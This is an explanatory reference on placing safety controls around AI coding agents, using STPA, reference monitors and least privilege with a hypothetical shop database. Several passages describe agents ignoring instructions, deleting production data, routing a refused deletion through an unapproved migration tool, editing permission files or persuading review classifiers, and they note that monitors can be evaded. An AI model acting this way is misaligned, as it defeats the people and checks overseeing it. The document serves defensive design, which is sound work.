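# Where to Put Safety Controls in Software Systems That Use AI Coding Agents

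## Coding agents and the layers that can constrain them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. Earlier programming assistants mostly suggested code for a person to accept, but current agents edit files, run shell commands, query databases and change cloud infrastructure themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, see this shift as the main source of the safety failures they study, because a model's mistake can now reach a configuration file or a server before anyone looks at it.

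Companies that use such agents write rules for them, such as never deleting production data, never pushing straight to the main branch, and never printing a password into a log. A company can put such a rule in the model's instructions, the software that runs the model's commands, the permissions of a database, the review process, or company policy. These places differ a good deal in what they can stop. To compare them, we need an account of how an agent acts and a theory of how accidents happen when software and people control one another. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed such a theory in safety engineering, an accident model called STAMP.

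### One request, from prompt to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent, "Remove the old discount codes feature, including its database table." The text goes first to the harness, the program around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a reading of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model produces text. The harness assembles what the model reads, carries out what the model requests, and holds most of the safety controls that users can configure.

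*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from OpenAI's standing instructions for the particular model, a list of tools with their parameters, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), any instructions from the user's own files, the current directory, and finally the developer's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it might name the shell tool and a command that searches the repository for the word "discount". The tool call is only a proposal, so nothing has happened on the machine yet. The harness then runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can repeat hundreds of times within one request, and it ends when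 the model replies with a message and no tool call.

After a few searches, the model proposes edits, and the harness writes them to disk. The model then proposes a command that drops a database table, which the harness can refuse to run. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists the checks that can stand between a proposal and its execution: permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and a pause for human approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users and administrators write rules that allow a call, deny it, or make the harness ask a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an allow rule cannot create an exception to a deny rule.

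If no rule stops the command, the harness runs it and sends it to the database with a credential. The database receives none of the conversation. It checks whether the credential permits dropping a table and, if so, drops the table.

The agent's code edits take effect more slowly. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. Automated tests run, a colleague reads the changes, the repository's settings determine who may merge, and a deployment system puts the merged code into production. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) recommends running quick checks such as linters and fast tests before integration, then repeating them in the pipeline alongside slower ones such as mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. People set all of these rules, including how many approvals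 a merge needs and which credential is stored on the machine where the agent runs.

In this example, the table was already gone when the pull request was opened. The reviewer will see a tidy deletion of old code, and could not have saved the data however carefully they read the pull request.

### Five layers

The machinery in the story, and the people who configured it, fall into five layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Two typical controls |
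|---|---|---|
| Model | Behaviour that depends on the model itself, through its training or through instructions it is asked to follow | Training to avoid destructive actions; written instructions |
| Harness | The program that supplies the model's context, executes its tool calls and can refuse them | Permission rules; the sandbox |
| Service | The databases, cloud accounts and repositories within the agent's reach | Credentials with narrow permissions; backups |
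| Pipeline | Everything between a proposed code change and production | Automated tests; mandatory review before a merge |
| Organisation | The people and policies that grant access, set rules, monitor agents and respond to incidents | Approval of access requests; monitoring of agent activity |

Harnesses vary widely in the safety controls they include. At the small end of the sample that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Mini-SWE-Agent is a research program of roughly 100 lines whose safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. At the other end, Codex combines policy rules, a second language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. Moving a model from one harness to another therefore changes which controls can constrain it.

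Even within one harness, the two typical controls, permission rules and a sandbox, apply to different actions. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for its Claude Code users, Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process before any tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and any programs they start. The sandbox does not govern the agent's built-in tool for reading files. Similarly, according to Bolin, Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from servers that the user connects through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, must enforce their own guardrails. A statement that an agent runs in a sandbox is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tools the sandbox covers.

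The system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave, is the hardest control to assign to a layer. People write it and the harness delivers it, so it could reasonably be assigned to either the organisation or the harness. Böckeler counts it as part of the harness, which is reasonable when the aim is better code. For enforcement, it is more useful to classify a control by what has to work for it to take effect. A deny rule blocks a matching command whatever the model outputs, but a system prompt has an effect only if the model follows it, so it belongs to the model layer. The instruction files that developers keep in their repositories are model-layer controls for the same reason.

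Claude Code takes a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. The harness passes the file to the model as context, and Anthropic offers "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially where instructions are vague or contradict each other. It advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. A company can also install a CLAUDE.md file for every employee that no individual setting can exclude, but the model may still not follow it. One of Anthropic's examples of such a file includes the line "Never push directly to main", which many teams would regard as absolute. In the same documentation, Anthropic directs administrators to use deny rules to block a command.

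An instruction stays in the same layer however strongly it is worded. Böckeler, in an interview with Software Engineering Radio, describes people writing "never ever do that" into these files. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case where a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. A single report like this doesn't show how often models disobey, but it does show that the instruction alone could not prevent the edit.

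Some controls are hard to assign to a layer. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews proposed actions in place of the user. The harness acts on the classifier's verdict regardless of what the working model would have done, so the control belongs to the harness layer, even though the verdict is a statistical judgement and will sometimes be wrong. Harness makers also move rules between layers. Barbaste and colleagues compared the same programs in April and July 2026 and found behavioural policy moving from prompt text into configuration. Such a policy changes layer only if the harness has code that reads the setting and acts on it.

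### Accidents without a broken part

The shop could lose its refund records along with the discount table even if every component did its job. Suppose the finance department still used that table for refunds, through a separate program in another repository. The model searched the repository it had, found no other use of the table, and did as the developer asked. The harness had no rule against the command, the database executed a valid instruction from a valid account, and the reviewer approved a correct code change.

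STAMP is a theory of accidents like this one. Leveson set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and restated it most recently in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). According to STAMP, accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because nothing adequately constrained how the components interact. It therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people have to decide which constraints the system's behaviour must satisfy and build something that enforces them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for practitioners, give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected contact with the ground. Those sensors were also expected to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software's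 requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Older methods of hazard analysis start from component failures. Failure modes and effects analysis works out the consequences of each component failing. Fault tree analysis connects failures into chains that end in an accident, and engineers then estimate probabilities and add barriers or spare parts to break the chain. These methods suit valves and relays, which wear out at measurable rates and more or less independently. Software does not wear out, and Leveson argues that most losses involving it come from flawed requirements, where the program did what its developers intended but the intention was unsafe. Investigators can also stop tracing a chain of failures too early. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, the official explanation blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without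 a safety disk in place. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, observes that managers had already switched off the chemical's refrigeration to save money and raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match.

STAMP treats component failures as one of several ways in which control can be inadequate. Evidence on whether analysts who use STAMP find more hazards in practice comes mainly from its proponents. Leveson and Thomas claimed in 2018 that STPA, the four-step hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP, had found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison. Leveson wrote more cautiously in 2026 that scientific evaluations and comparisons "are beginning".

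Engineers have already extended the theory from aircraft and chemical plants to software services. USENIX's *Constraints and Controls* (2020) presented it to the engineers who keep such services running, and Google's reliability engineers, writing for USENIX, later applied it to one of their own outages. At Google, a program called the quota rightsizer automatically reduced a service's allotment of computing resources when the service wasn't using all of it. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota to match, as designed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice of the pending change. When the reduction took effect, a significant outage followed. The false usage figure was a fault in the ordinary sense, but a more reliable rightsizer would still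 have applied it.

### The vocabulary of control

STAMP describes the rightsizer, the agent and the reviewer in the same terms, and six of them are needed from the start.

A *loss* is damage to anything that people with a stake in the system value. Examples include permanently losing the refund records, a customer's data becoming public, and a day when the shop cannot take orders.

A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, it is a hazard if production records can be deleted and nobody can restore them. This state can last for months without harm, as long as no command deletes the records, and engineers can still fix it during that time. Google's system was in a hazardous state throughout the waiting period.

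A *controller* is anything that directs a process and is supposed to keep it within bounds. It issues commands, called *control actions*, and learns about the results through *feedback*. The agent is a controller of the database. The command to drop the table is a control action, and the output confirming the deletion is feedback. The developer is in turn a controller of the agent. The typed request is the control action, and the agent's closing message is the feedback. A reviewer's control action is approving or rejecting the pull request, and test results are part of the reviewer's feedback.

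A *process model* is a controller's picture of the state of what it controls. The agent dropped the table because, according to its process model, nothing used the table any more. Human controllers have process models too, such as a reviewer's belief that the tests would catch a missing table. Much of a coding agent's process model depends on what the harness has put into the prompt, which can change during a task. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so the language model may then work from a condensed account of what it found an hour earlier.

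Leveson and Thomas warn that a diagram of who controls what "does not assume obedience". An arrow from a developer to an agent shows that the developer can send instructions, but the analyst still has to examine whether the agent will follow them. A system prompt should be treated the same way. It is hard to say whether a model that deletes the wrong table has failed or has worked as designed, since nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and there is no full specification to compare it with. Under STAMP, an analyst can leave that question open and ask which constraint should have prevented the deletion and what was there to enforce it.

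For the online shop, the constraint might be that no agent may delete production data without a tested backup and the consent of everyone who uses the data. The model can read this rule, the harness can block some of the commands that would violate it, and the database can reject the agent's credential, but only people can find out whether the finance department still needs a table. Somebody also has to keep the rule up to date as tables and departments change. For this and every other constraint on its coding agents, a company has to decide which layer can enforce it and who must own it.

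## How STPA turns a possible loss into safety constraints

A company can use STPA to work out its safety constraints before assigning them to layers. The method starts from the losses people want to avoid and works down to the conditions that would prevent them. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and find scenarios that explain how those actions or hazards could occur.

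In March 2025 the standards body SAE International published J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), the first STPA standard meant for every industry. It keeps the four steps. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years. STPA can also be applied to a database. The standard lists site reliability engineering among the method's uses and gives the example of Google Maps, where the thing under control is "pure data rather than a physical process".

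Suppose a developer at the online shop writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, to prevent any two orders from sharing an order number. The migration fails in the test environment, a copy of the shop's system filled with made-up data, because some of the orders there have the same number. The developer asks a coding agent to fix it. One reasonable fix is to empty the orders table, load clean sample data and run the migration again, which would be harmless in the test database. But the agent connects with a password from a settings file, and the same password also opens the production database, where the shop keeps its real orders.

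### Step 1: losses, hazards and their inversion

The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they value, and writes down the loss of each thing. Two losses are enough for the shop:

- L-1: The shop permanently loses customers' orders.
- L-2: The shop cannot take orders for a day.

The analyst then looks for the hazards that can lead to these losses and records in brackets which losses each hazard can lead to. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint.

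| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: Production is missing records that the shop still needs [L-1, L-2] | SC-1: Production must contain every record that the shop still needs |
| H-2: The shop has production records that nobody could restore [L-1] | SC-2: Someone must be able to restore every production record |
| H-3: The structure of the production database does not match the program that uses it [L-2] | SC-3: The structure of the production database must match the program that uses it |

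Turning a hazard into a constraint is mechanical, so most of the skill lies in choosing the hazards. A hazard has to be something the system's designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind and may not control where the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The handbook also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards is meant to define it. It suggests combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

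This rule also keeps causes, such as "the agent has a production password", off the list of hazards. An analyst who wrote that down as the hazard could easily overlook other ways for orders to disappear, such as a developer's typing mistake or a faulty clean-up job. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), however, list excess permissions as a hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their study of coding agents at a generic AI company. They also expect different analysts working from the same material to produce different control structures and hazards. STPA links every constraint to a loss in writing, so a colleague can see such choices and dispute them.

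A constraint can take three forms. SC-1 is preventive: production must contain every record that the shop still needs. The second form applies once prevention has failed, and Leveson and Thomas write it as "if the hazard occurs, then". For H-1, the constraint would be that if records go missing from production, the shop must notice and restore them before any customer's order goes astray. Carlucci and colleagues add an informal third form, for recovery after a loss. For example, if some orders are permanently lost, the shop must rebuild what it can from payment records and return the database to a safe state.

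None of these constraints prescribes a solution. In the handbook's aviation example, the constraint is that if two aircraft come too close, something must detect this and prevent a collision. It does not call for a collision avoidance system. If the shop wrote "take a backup every hour" at this point, it would accept losing up to an hour's orders without discussing it.

### Step 2: the control structure

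The second step maps who or what directs whom, and what feedback each controller receives. The engineering manager is at the top of the shop's structure, and assigns work to the developer, decides which passwords the developer may have, and sets the rules on which commands need approval. The manager receives progress reports and an occasional incident report as feedback.

The developer directs the agent by typing requests, answering approval prompts and, if necessary, pressing a stop button. The developer sees the agent's messages, its proposed edits and the approval prompts. The agent directs the database by proposing commands, which the harness either runs or holds until the developer answers. The agent then receives either the output or a notice of refusal. The two databases at the bottom, test and production, return results and error messages in the same format.

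The map has to include everything the password can open. Nobody at the shop intended the agent to work on production, so an analyst who drew only the intended links would leave production out, and the rest of the analysis would miss the main danger.

The analyst then assigns responsibilities to each controller. Leveson and Thomas treat these as a refinement of the safety constraints. Each responsibility is something a controller has to do so that the controllers together enforce the constraints. In their aircraft example, the brake control unit has to brake automatically on landing and pulse the brakes in a skid. The flight crew has to monitor the braking and brake manually if the unit malfunctions.

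Each controller's responsibilities determine what feedback it needs. To pulse the brakes in a skid, the control unit has to detect the skid, so it needs a signal such as wheel speed. If the developer at the shop is responsible for approving only commands that leave production alone, the developer needs to know which database each command will reach. But the approval prompt shows only the command's text, and the command to empty the orders table is the same for both databases. The manager also lacks feedback, having approved the password two years ago and received no report since on what it opens.

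Suppose the shop tries to close the first gap by changing the prompt to also show the database's name. The next two steps test whether that is enough.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to give it when the system needs it, give it when it causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it for too long. The analyst checks every command in the control structure for all four. Here are the results for two commands at the shop.

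| Type | The agent runs a destructive command | The developer approves a command |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not remove a half-built table when a migration has failed midway in production [H-3] | The developer does not approve the removal of a half-built table when a migration has failed midway in production [H-3] |
| Given | The agent empties the orders table when its connection leads to production [H-1] | The developer approves emptying the orders table when the agent's connection leads to production [H-1] |
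| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an old column in production before it has copied the contents to the new one [H-1] | The developer approves deleting an old production backup before anyone has tested the new one [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent stops a command that is replacing the production orders after it has removed the old rows and before it has loaded the new ones [H-1] | The developer's standing approval for delete commands stays in force after the agent's connection changes from test to production [H-1] |

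The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. A single click on "approve" has none, so an analyst would mark that cell "not applicable" if the harness offered only single approvals. The type is relevant here because a standing approval remains in effect over time.

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. The context makes the command unsafe. Emptying the orders table is a sensible repair in the test database, so a rule banning the command everywhere would also block the work the developer asked for.

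Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe the actual state of the system, whatever the controller believes about it. "When the agent wrongly takes production for test" does not belong in this table because it is one possible cause of the action, and Step 4 covers causes. The context also has to be precise. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a vehicle "too early". "While the vehicle's thrusters are on" describes the same danger more usefully, because it gives an engineer a condition to design against.

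To find such contexts, Thomas breaks them into variables and checks every combination of their values. For the command to empty the orders table, three variables seem relevant: whether the connection leads to production, whether the shop still needs the records, and whether someone could restore them. Of the eight combinations, running the command causes H-1 in the two where the connection leads to production and the shop still needs the records. STPA counts the command as unsafe in both, even though the records could be restored in one of them, because a safeguard such as a backup might not work.

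The thesis also concludes that a controller can avoid an unsafe action only if its process model contains the variables that make the action unsafe. Here the agent would have to know which database it is connected to and whether the shop still needs the records. It can query the database to find out which one it is, but it may have to rely on people to tell it whether the records are still needed.

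The resulting list may be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after Thomas's procedure found hazardous actions that earlier analyses had missed. Even a complete set of types would not guarantee a complete list of contexts, because the analyst still has to think of the right variables, as Thomas acknowledges in his thesis.

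Analysts are also supposed to go back and correct earlier steps. While filling in the table, someone at the shop might notice that the agent could copy real orders into the test database, where every contractor can read customers' addresses. This is plainly undesirable but leads to none of the three hazards, so the analyst should add a hazard for the disclosure of customer data and a corresponding loss. The example omits both to stay small.

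Finally, the analyst inverts each unsafe control action, as Step 1 inverted each hazard, to get a constraint on a particular controller. For example, the developer must not approve emptying the orders table when the agent is connected to production.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons why the developer might approve the wrong command despite a constraint against it, or why the same harm might follow even if the developer does everything right. The 2018 handbook divides scenarios into these two groups. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) splits each group in two, which gives four classes. The analyst can apply all four to the same entry in the table: the developer approves emptying the orders table when the agent's connection leads to production.

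In the first class, the controller receives correct feedback but still decides wrongly. For example, the new prompt shows the production database's name, "orders-main", but the developer approves the command because the team's test databases have similar names and the previous dozen requests on this task were harmless.

In the second class, the feedback is wrong, late or missing. The prompt displays "test" although the connection leads to production, because a colleague pasted the production address under the heading "test" in the settings file last month. The harness takes the label from that file and displays it as its makers intended. The Mars Polar Lander's sensors also worked as specified when they sent false touchdown signals, which Thomas puts in this class.

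The third and fourth classes assume that the controller makes the right decision. In the third, something goes wrong between the controller and the thing it controls, so the decision is not carried out. For example, suppose a developer is shown two requests, one to count the rows in the orders table and one to empty it. The developer approves the first and rejects the second, but a fault in the harness swaps the two answers and the table is emptied. STPA also covers ordinary software bugs like this one.

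In the fourth class, the controlled process receives the decision correctly but does not respond as expected. The developer rejects the command, the harness blocks it, and the agent receives the refusal. The agent then writes the same deletion into the migration file and runs the migration tool, which needs no approval, so the orders are deleted anyway. The agent may simply have tried another way to finish its task after the first returned an error, without intending to evade the developer.

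Adding the database's name to the prompt helps only if the name is correct, the developer recognises it, the harness carries out the developer's answer, and the agent has no other route to the same result. The change is still worth making, but the shop should not rely on it alone. If the agent's connection could not change production, the orders would survive in all four scenarios.

The handbook warns against just listing causes at this stage, such as "mislabelled settings file" or "tired developer", because a list doesn't show how causes combine. In the first scenario, the similar names might do no harm without the dozen routine approvals before them.

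Thomas recommends writing the four broad scenarios first, looking for a solution to each, and adding detail only where none is found. He reports that analysts found overlooked causes with the new approach in every case during eight years of trials, in fields from nuclear power to software and at companies including Google. He concedes that the approach takes longer to teach, and says it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform. Because Thomas invented the approach, his account of the trials is stronger evidence that it is workable than that it is better than the alternatives. Vernacchia cites the new scenarios as an example of the improvements that users of the SAE standard should follow.

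### What must hold, and who must see to it

The constraints from Step 1 are about "production" or "the shop", which is normal at the start of an analysis. Standard STPA then divides the work among particular controllers, through the responsibilities in Step 2 and the controller constraints in Step 3. If the constraints still read "the system must detect", as several of those in Carlucci and colleagues' study do, the work has not been divided. For example, if a policy says that the shop must notice missing orders, the developer may expect the database to raise an alarm, the manager may expect the developer to have set one up, and quite possibly neither has checked.

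The following constraints for the invented shop combine the results of all four steps. They too are unfinished, because they specify what must hold but not which layer can enforce it.

1. Work on the test environment must leave production unchanged. [H-1, H-3]
2. Every production record must be restorable, and a recent trial must have shown that the restoration works. [H-2]
3. Production records must stay in place until everyone who depends on them has agreed to their removal. [H-1]
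4. A change to the structure of the production database must either finish or leave no trace. [H-3]
5. Whoever decides on a destructive command must know which database the command will actually reach. [H-1]
6. An approval must cover only one command on one database, and a refusal must also cover every other route to the same result. [H-1, H-3]
7. If records go missing from production, the deletion must stop and the records must be back before any customer's order goes astray. [H-1]
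8. If orders are gone for good, the shop must rebuild what it can from payment records, and agents must stay out of production until someone has found and removed the cause. [L-1]

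## What a layer needs before it can enforce a constraint

Each of the shop's eight constraints needs a component that can enforce it. Enforcement requires the authority to stop a command, the information to judge it, and the time to do both, and a component in the control structure may lack any of these.

To control a process, a controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, a model of the process, and a means of observing its state. Google's reliability engineers quote these four conditions in explaining why they adopted STAMP, Leveson's accident model. They credit the conditions to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and Leveson later built them into STAMP.

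Coding agents require two more conditions, one about time and one about independence. Together, the six conditions form a test of whether a component is a suitable place for a safety control. The conditions come from older work, but their combination into one test is this reference's own.

1. **Goal:** Does the component have the constraint in a form it can apply?
2. **Action:** Can it stop the action that would break the constraint, by whatever route the action comes?
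3. **Model:** Does its picture of the system include the variables that make the action unsafe?
4. **Observation:** Does it receive the true values of those variables?
5. **Time:** Can it detect, decide and act before the harm is irreversible?
6. **Independence:** Is it out of the agent's power to change or persuade it?

A component that passes all six parts can enforce that constraint. One that fails any part may still make violations rarer, which is often worthwhile, but the company should not count on it to prevent the loss.

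### Goal, action, model and observation

Before a database can enforce a written policy, someone has to translate it into a permission, and some of the meaning is usually lost. "Keep the records that anyone still needs" may become "this account cannot delete rows", a cruder rule that the database can apply. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) recommends a similar translation for coding conventions, replacing long instruction files with rules that a tool, such as a strict linter or a type checker, enforces before the code runs.

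The action condition rules out more controls than one might expect. In the discount-table example, the reviewer had full authority over the pull request but could not stop the command that had already dropped the table. Similarly, an alarm that sends an email can't stop anything unless someone with the authority to intervene reads the email.

The model condition and the observation condition are easy to confuse, but failures of each need different fixes. The developer at the approval prompt knows that emptying the production orders table would be a disaster, but cannot see which database the command will reach. Better feedback would help. The production database has a reliable record of its own identity but no variable for whether the finance department still uses a table, so someone would have to add a way to represent that fact and then supply it.

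The agent itself can fail to meet either condition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes among the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. For example, the agent may assume that a shared resource belongs to a test.

### Time

A controller can satisfy all four of Ashby's conditions and still be useless if it acts too late. The total time it takes to detect an action, decide and intervene must be shorter than the time until the harm is irreversible. Ashby's conditions work well for a thermostat because a two-minute delay only leaves the room briefly too cold, but a deletion may be impossible to correct afterwards.

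IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI runs a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, within 30 minutes according to the company. In one real incident, an agent's deletion took 9 seconds. A review after 30 minutes would be 200 times too slow to stop such a deletion, and one ten times faster would still be 20 times too slow. The delay could also be longer than 30 minutes, since that time is counted from the end of the session and the deletion may have happened near the start.

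Such a review can reveal the permission that allowed the deletion, and perhaps prevent the next one. But to protect the data from the first deletion, the shop has to change something other than the speed of the review.

One option is to judge the command before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, predicts the resulting state, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids the state, the monitor discards the call and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the call goes ahead. A slow decision doesn't endanger the data, because the call can't run until the monitor releases it. But the model condition becomes harder to meet, because the monitor has to predict what the call will do. That is fairly easy for a command that deletes one named table and much harder for a command that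 runs a script.

The other option is to delay the harm. If the production database kept deleted rows for 24 hours before erasing them, a review after 30 minutes would leave 23 and a half hours to restore them. Somebody would still have to receive the finding and restore the rows. Google's quota system delayed a mistaken reduction for several weeks, which was ample time to correct it, but nobody observed the mistake because the system sent no notification.

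### Independence

Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a coding agent can alter or persuade its controller. If the harness keeps its permission rules in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can change what it is allowed to do. If the controller is a person or another language model, the agent's text may persuade it.

To make the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode harder to persuade, Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot argue, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

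This independence limits what the classifier can observe. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query result or invented it. Designers can address this by giving the controller facts through a channel that the agent does not write to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives the repository's current status before any command that could discard unsaved changes. The shop's harness could similarly query the database for its identity instead of relying on the agent's description or the label in the settings file.

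Developers are open to persuasion too. An agent may in good faith describe a deletion as "resetting the test data", and a developer who accepts that description has not checked the command independently. Model-layer controls always fail the independence test because they rely on the model to restrain itself. Training can make a model very unlikely to break a rule, which reduces how often it needs restraining but does not provide an independent check.

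### The reference monitor and least privilege

Computer security engineers faced the same problem when people with different security clearances began sharing a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how to protect a shared computer from a malicious user who was authorized to use it and could write programs. The report describes a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

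Anderson sets three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. The first requirement is part of independence, and the second is the action condition applied to every route. The third is about evidence, because without complete testing nobody can be sure the other two hold.

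The second requirement matters for coding agents because any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and fully testable. Anderson applies this to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended. GCOS III could not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

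By Anderson's reasoning, the shop made its migration tool part of its security apparatus by exempting it from approval. But the tool would run whatever the agent wrote, including a deletion the developer had just refused.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's criteria to today's coding agents and concludes that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three. Moving the rules out of the model is necessary but not sufficient. In the paper's tests, some checks covered only individual tools, so an agent restricted in one tool could get the same result with another.

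In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder developed these ideas into a set of design principles. One of them, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They are wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The developer's standing approval for delete commands, which stayed in force after the connection changed, is such a remembered result.

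*Least privilege* requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. This reduces the number of things a monitor has to catch. If the agent's password opened only the test database, the shop would need no rule to recognise dangerous production commands, whatever their wording or the tool used to send them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the agent need not hold the credential at all. A policy engine decides whether an action may proceed, and a reference monitor enforces the decision and can add the credential to an approved web request on the server side. If the shop used this design, a script written by the agent would have no password to log in with.

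A third principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. This is a reason not to configure a harness to allow all shell commands except those on a list of bad ones.

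### What only the endpoints can decide

All this favours small, simple checks close to the data. But in a later paper, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that some functions in a layered system can be complete and correct only with knowledge that the application at the endpoints has.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but the file can still be damaged on the first computer's disk, in either computer's memory, or by a bug in the copying program. The application therefore has to compare a checksum of the finished copy with one of the original. Better checks in the network can then reduce the number of retries, but they can't replace this comparison.

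The same argument applies to deleting data. The endpoints here are the people who use the records, and no permission setting can determine whether they still need them.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe the danger of trusting a lower layer too much. Gateways at M.I.T. checked data on each hop between them, and programmers who knew this assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. The fault gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printed listings.

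The two traditions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different requirements. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and they accept that a network might encrypt all traffic to guard against a misbehaving program. The encryption is there to contain an application that does its job badly, not to do that job for it.

A credential without the right to delete is a firewall in this sense. It cannot distinguish a good deletion from a bad one, but it can ensure that an agent never makes that decision alone. The shop can then let people decide and have the database block deletions until they have. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement a *prescript*, which their paper's glossary defines as a rule that someone must follow before access, giving people a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

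### When several controls fail together

If no single control is perfect, a company may hope that several together will be enough. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of dangerous commands, and their misses are independent. All three would miss the same command 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so 10 out of 10,000 dangerous commands would get through.

Suppose a common cause disables all three controls in 2% of cases, and they behave as before in the other 98%. The combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Roughly 210 of the 10,000 commands get through, 21 times as many as before. Adding a fourth control with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 2.0%, while halving how often the common cause occurs would lower it to 1.1%.

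Testing the controls separately would not reveal the problem. Each would miss 11.8% of commands (the 2% plus a tenth of the remaining 98%), which is close to the original 10%. An engineer who multiplied the three measured rates would expect a combined rate of about 0.16%, but the actual rate would be nearly 13 times higher.

The shop's mislabelled settings file is a plausible common cause of failure. Suppose the agent reads the label to find out where it is connected, the approval prompt displays the same label, and a deny rule blocks deletions only on connections marked "production". The shop would appear to have three controls, but one wrong label would defeat them all.

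Leveson and Thomas criticise traditional risk calculations for assuming that components operate independently, and an aviation case illustrates the danger. The manufacturer of an aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke by opening valves, but the malfunction that created the smoke also cut the system's power.

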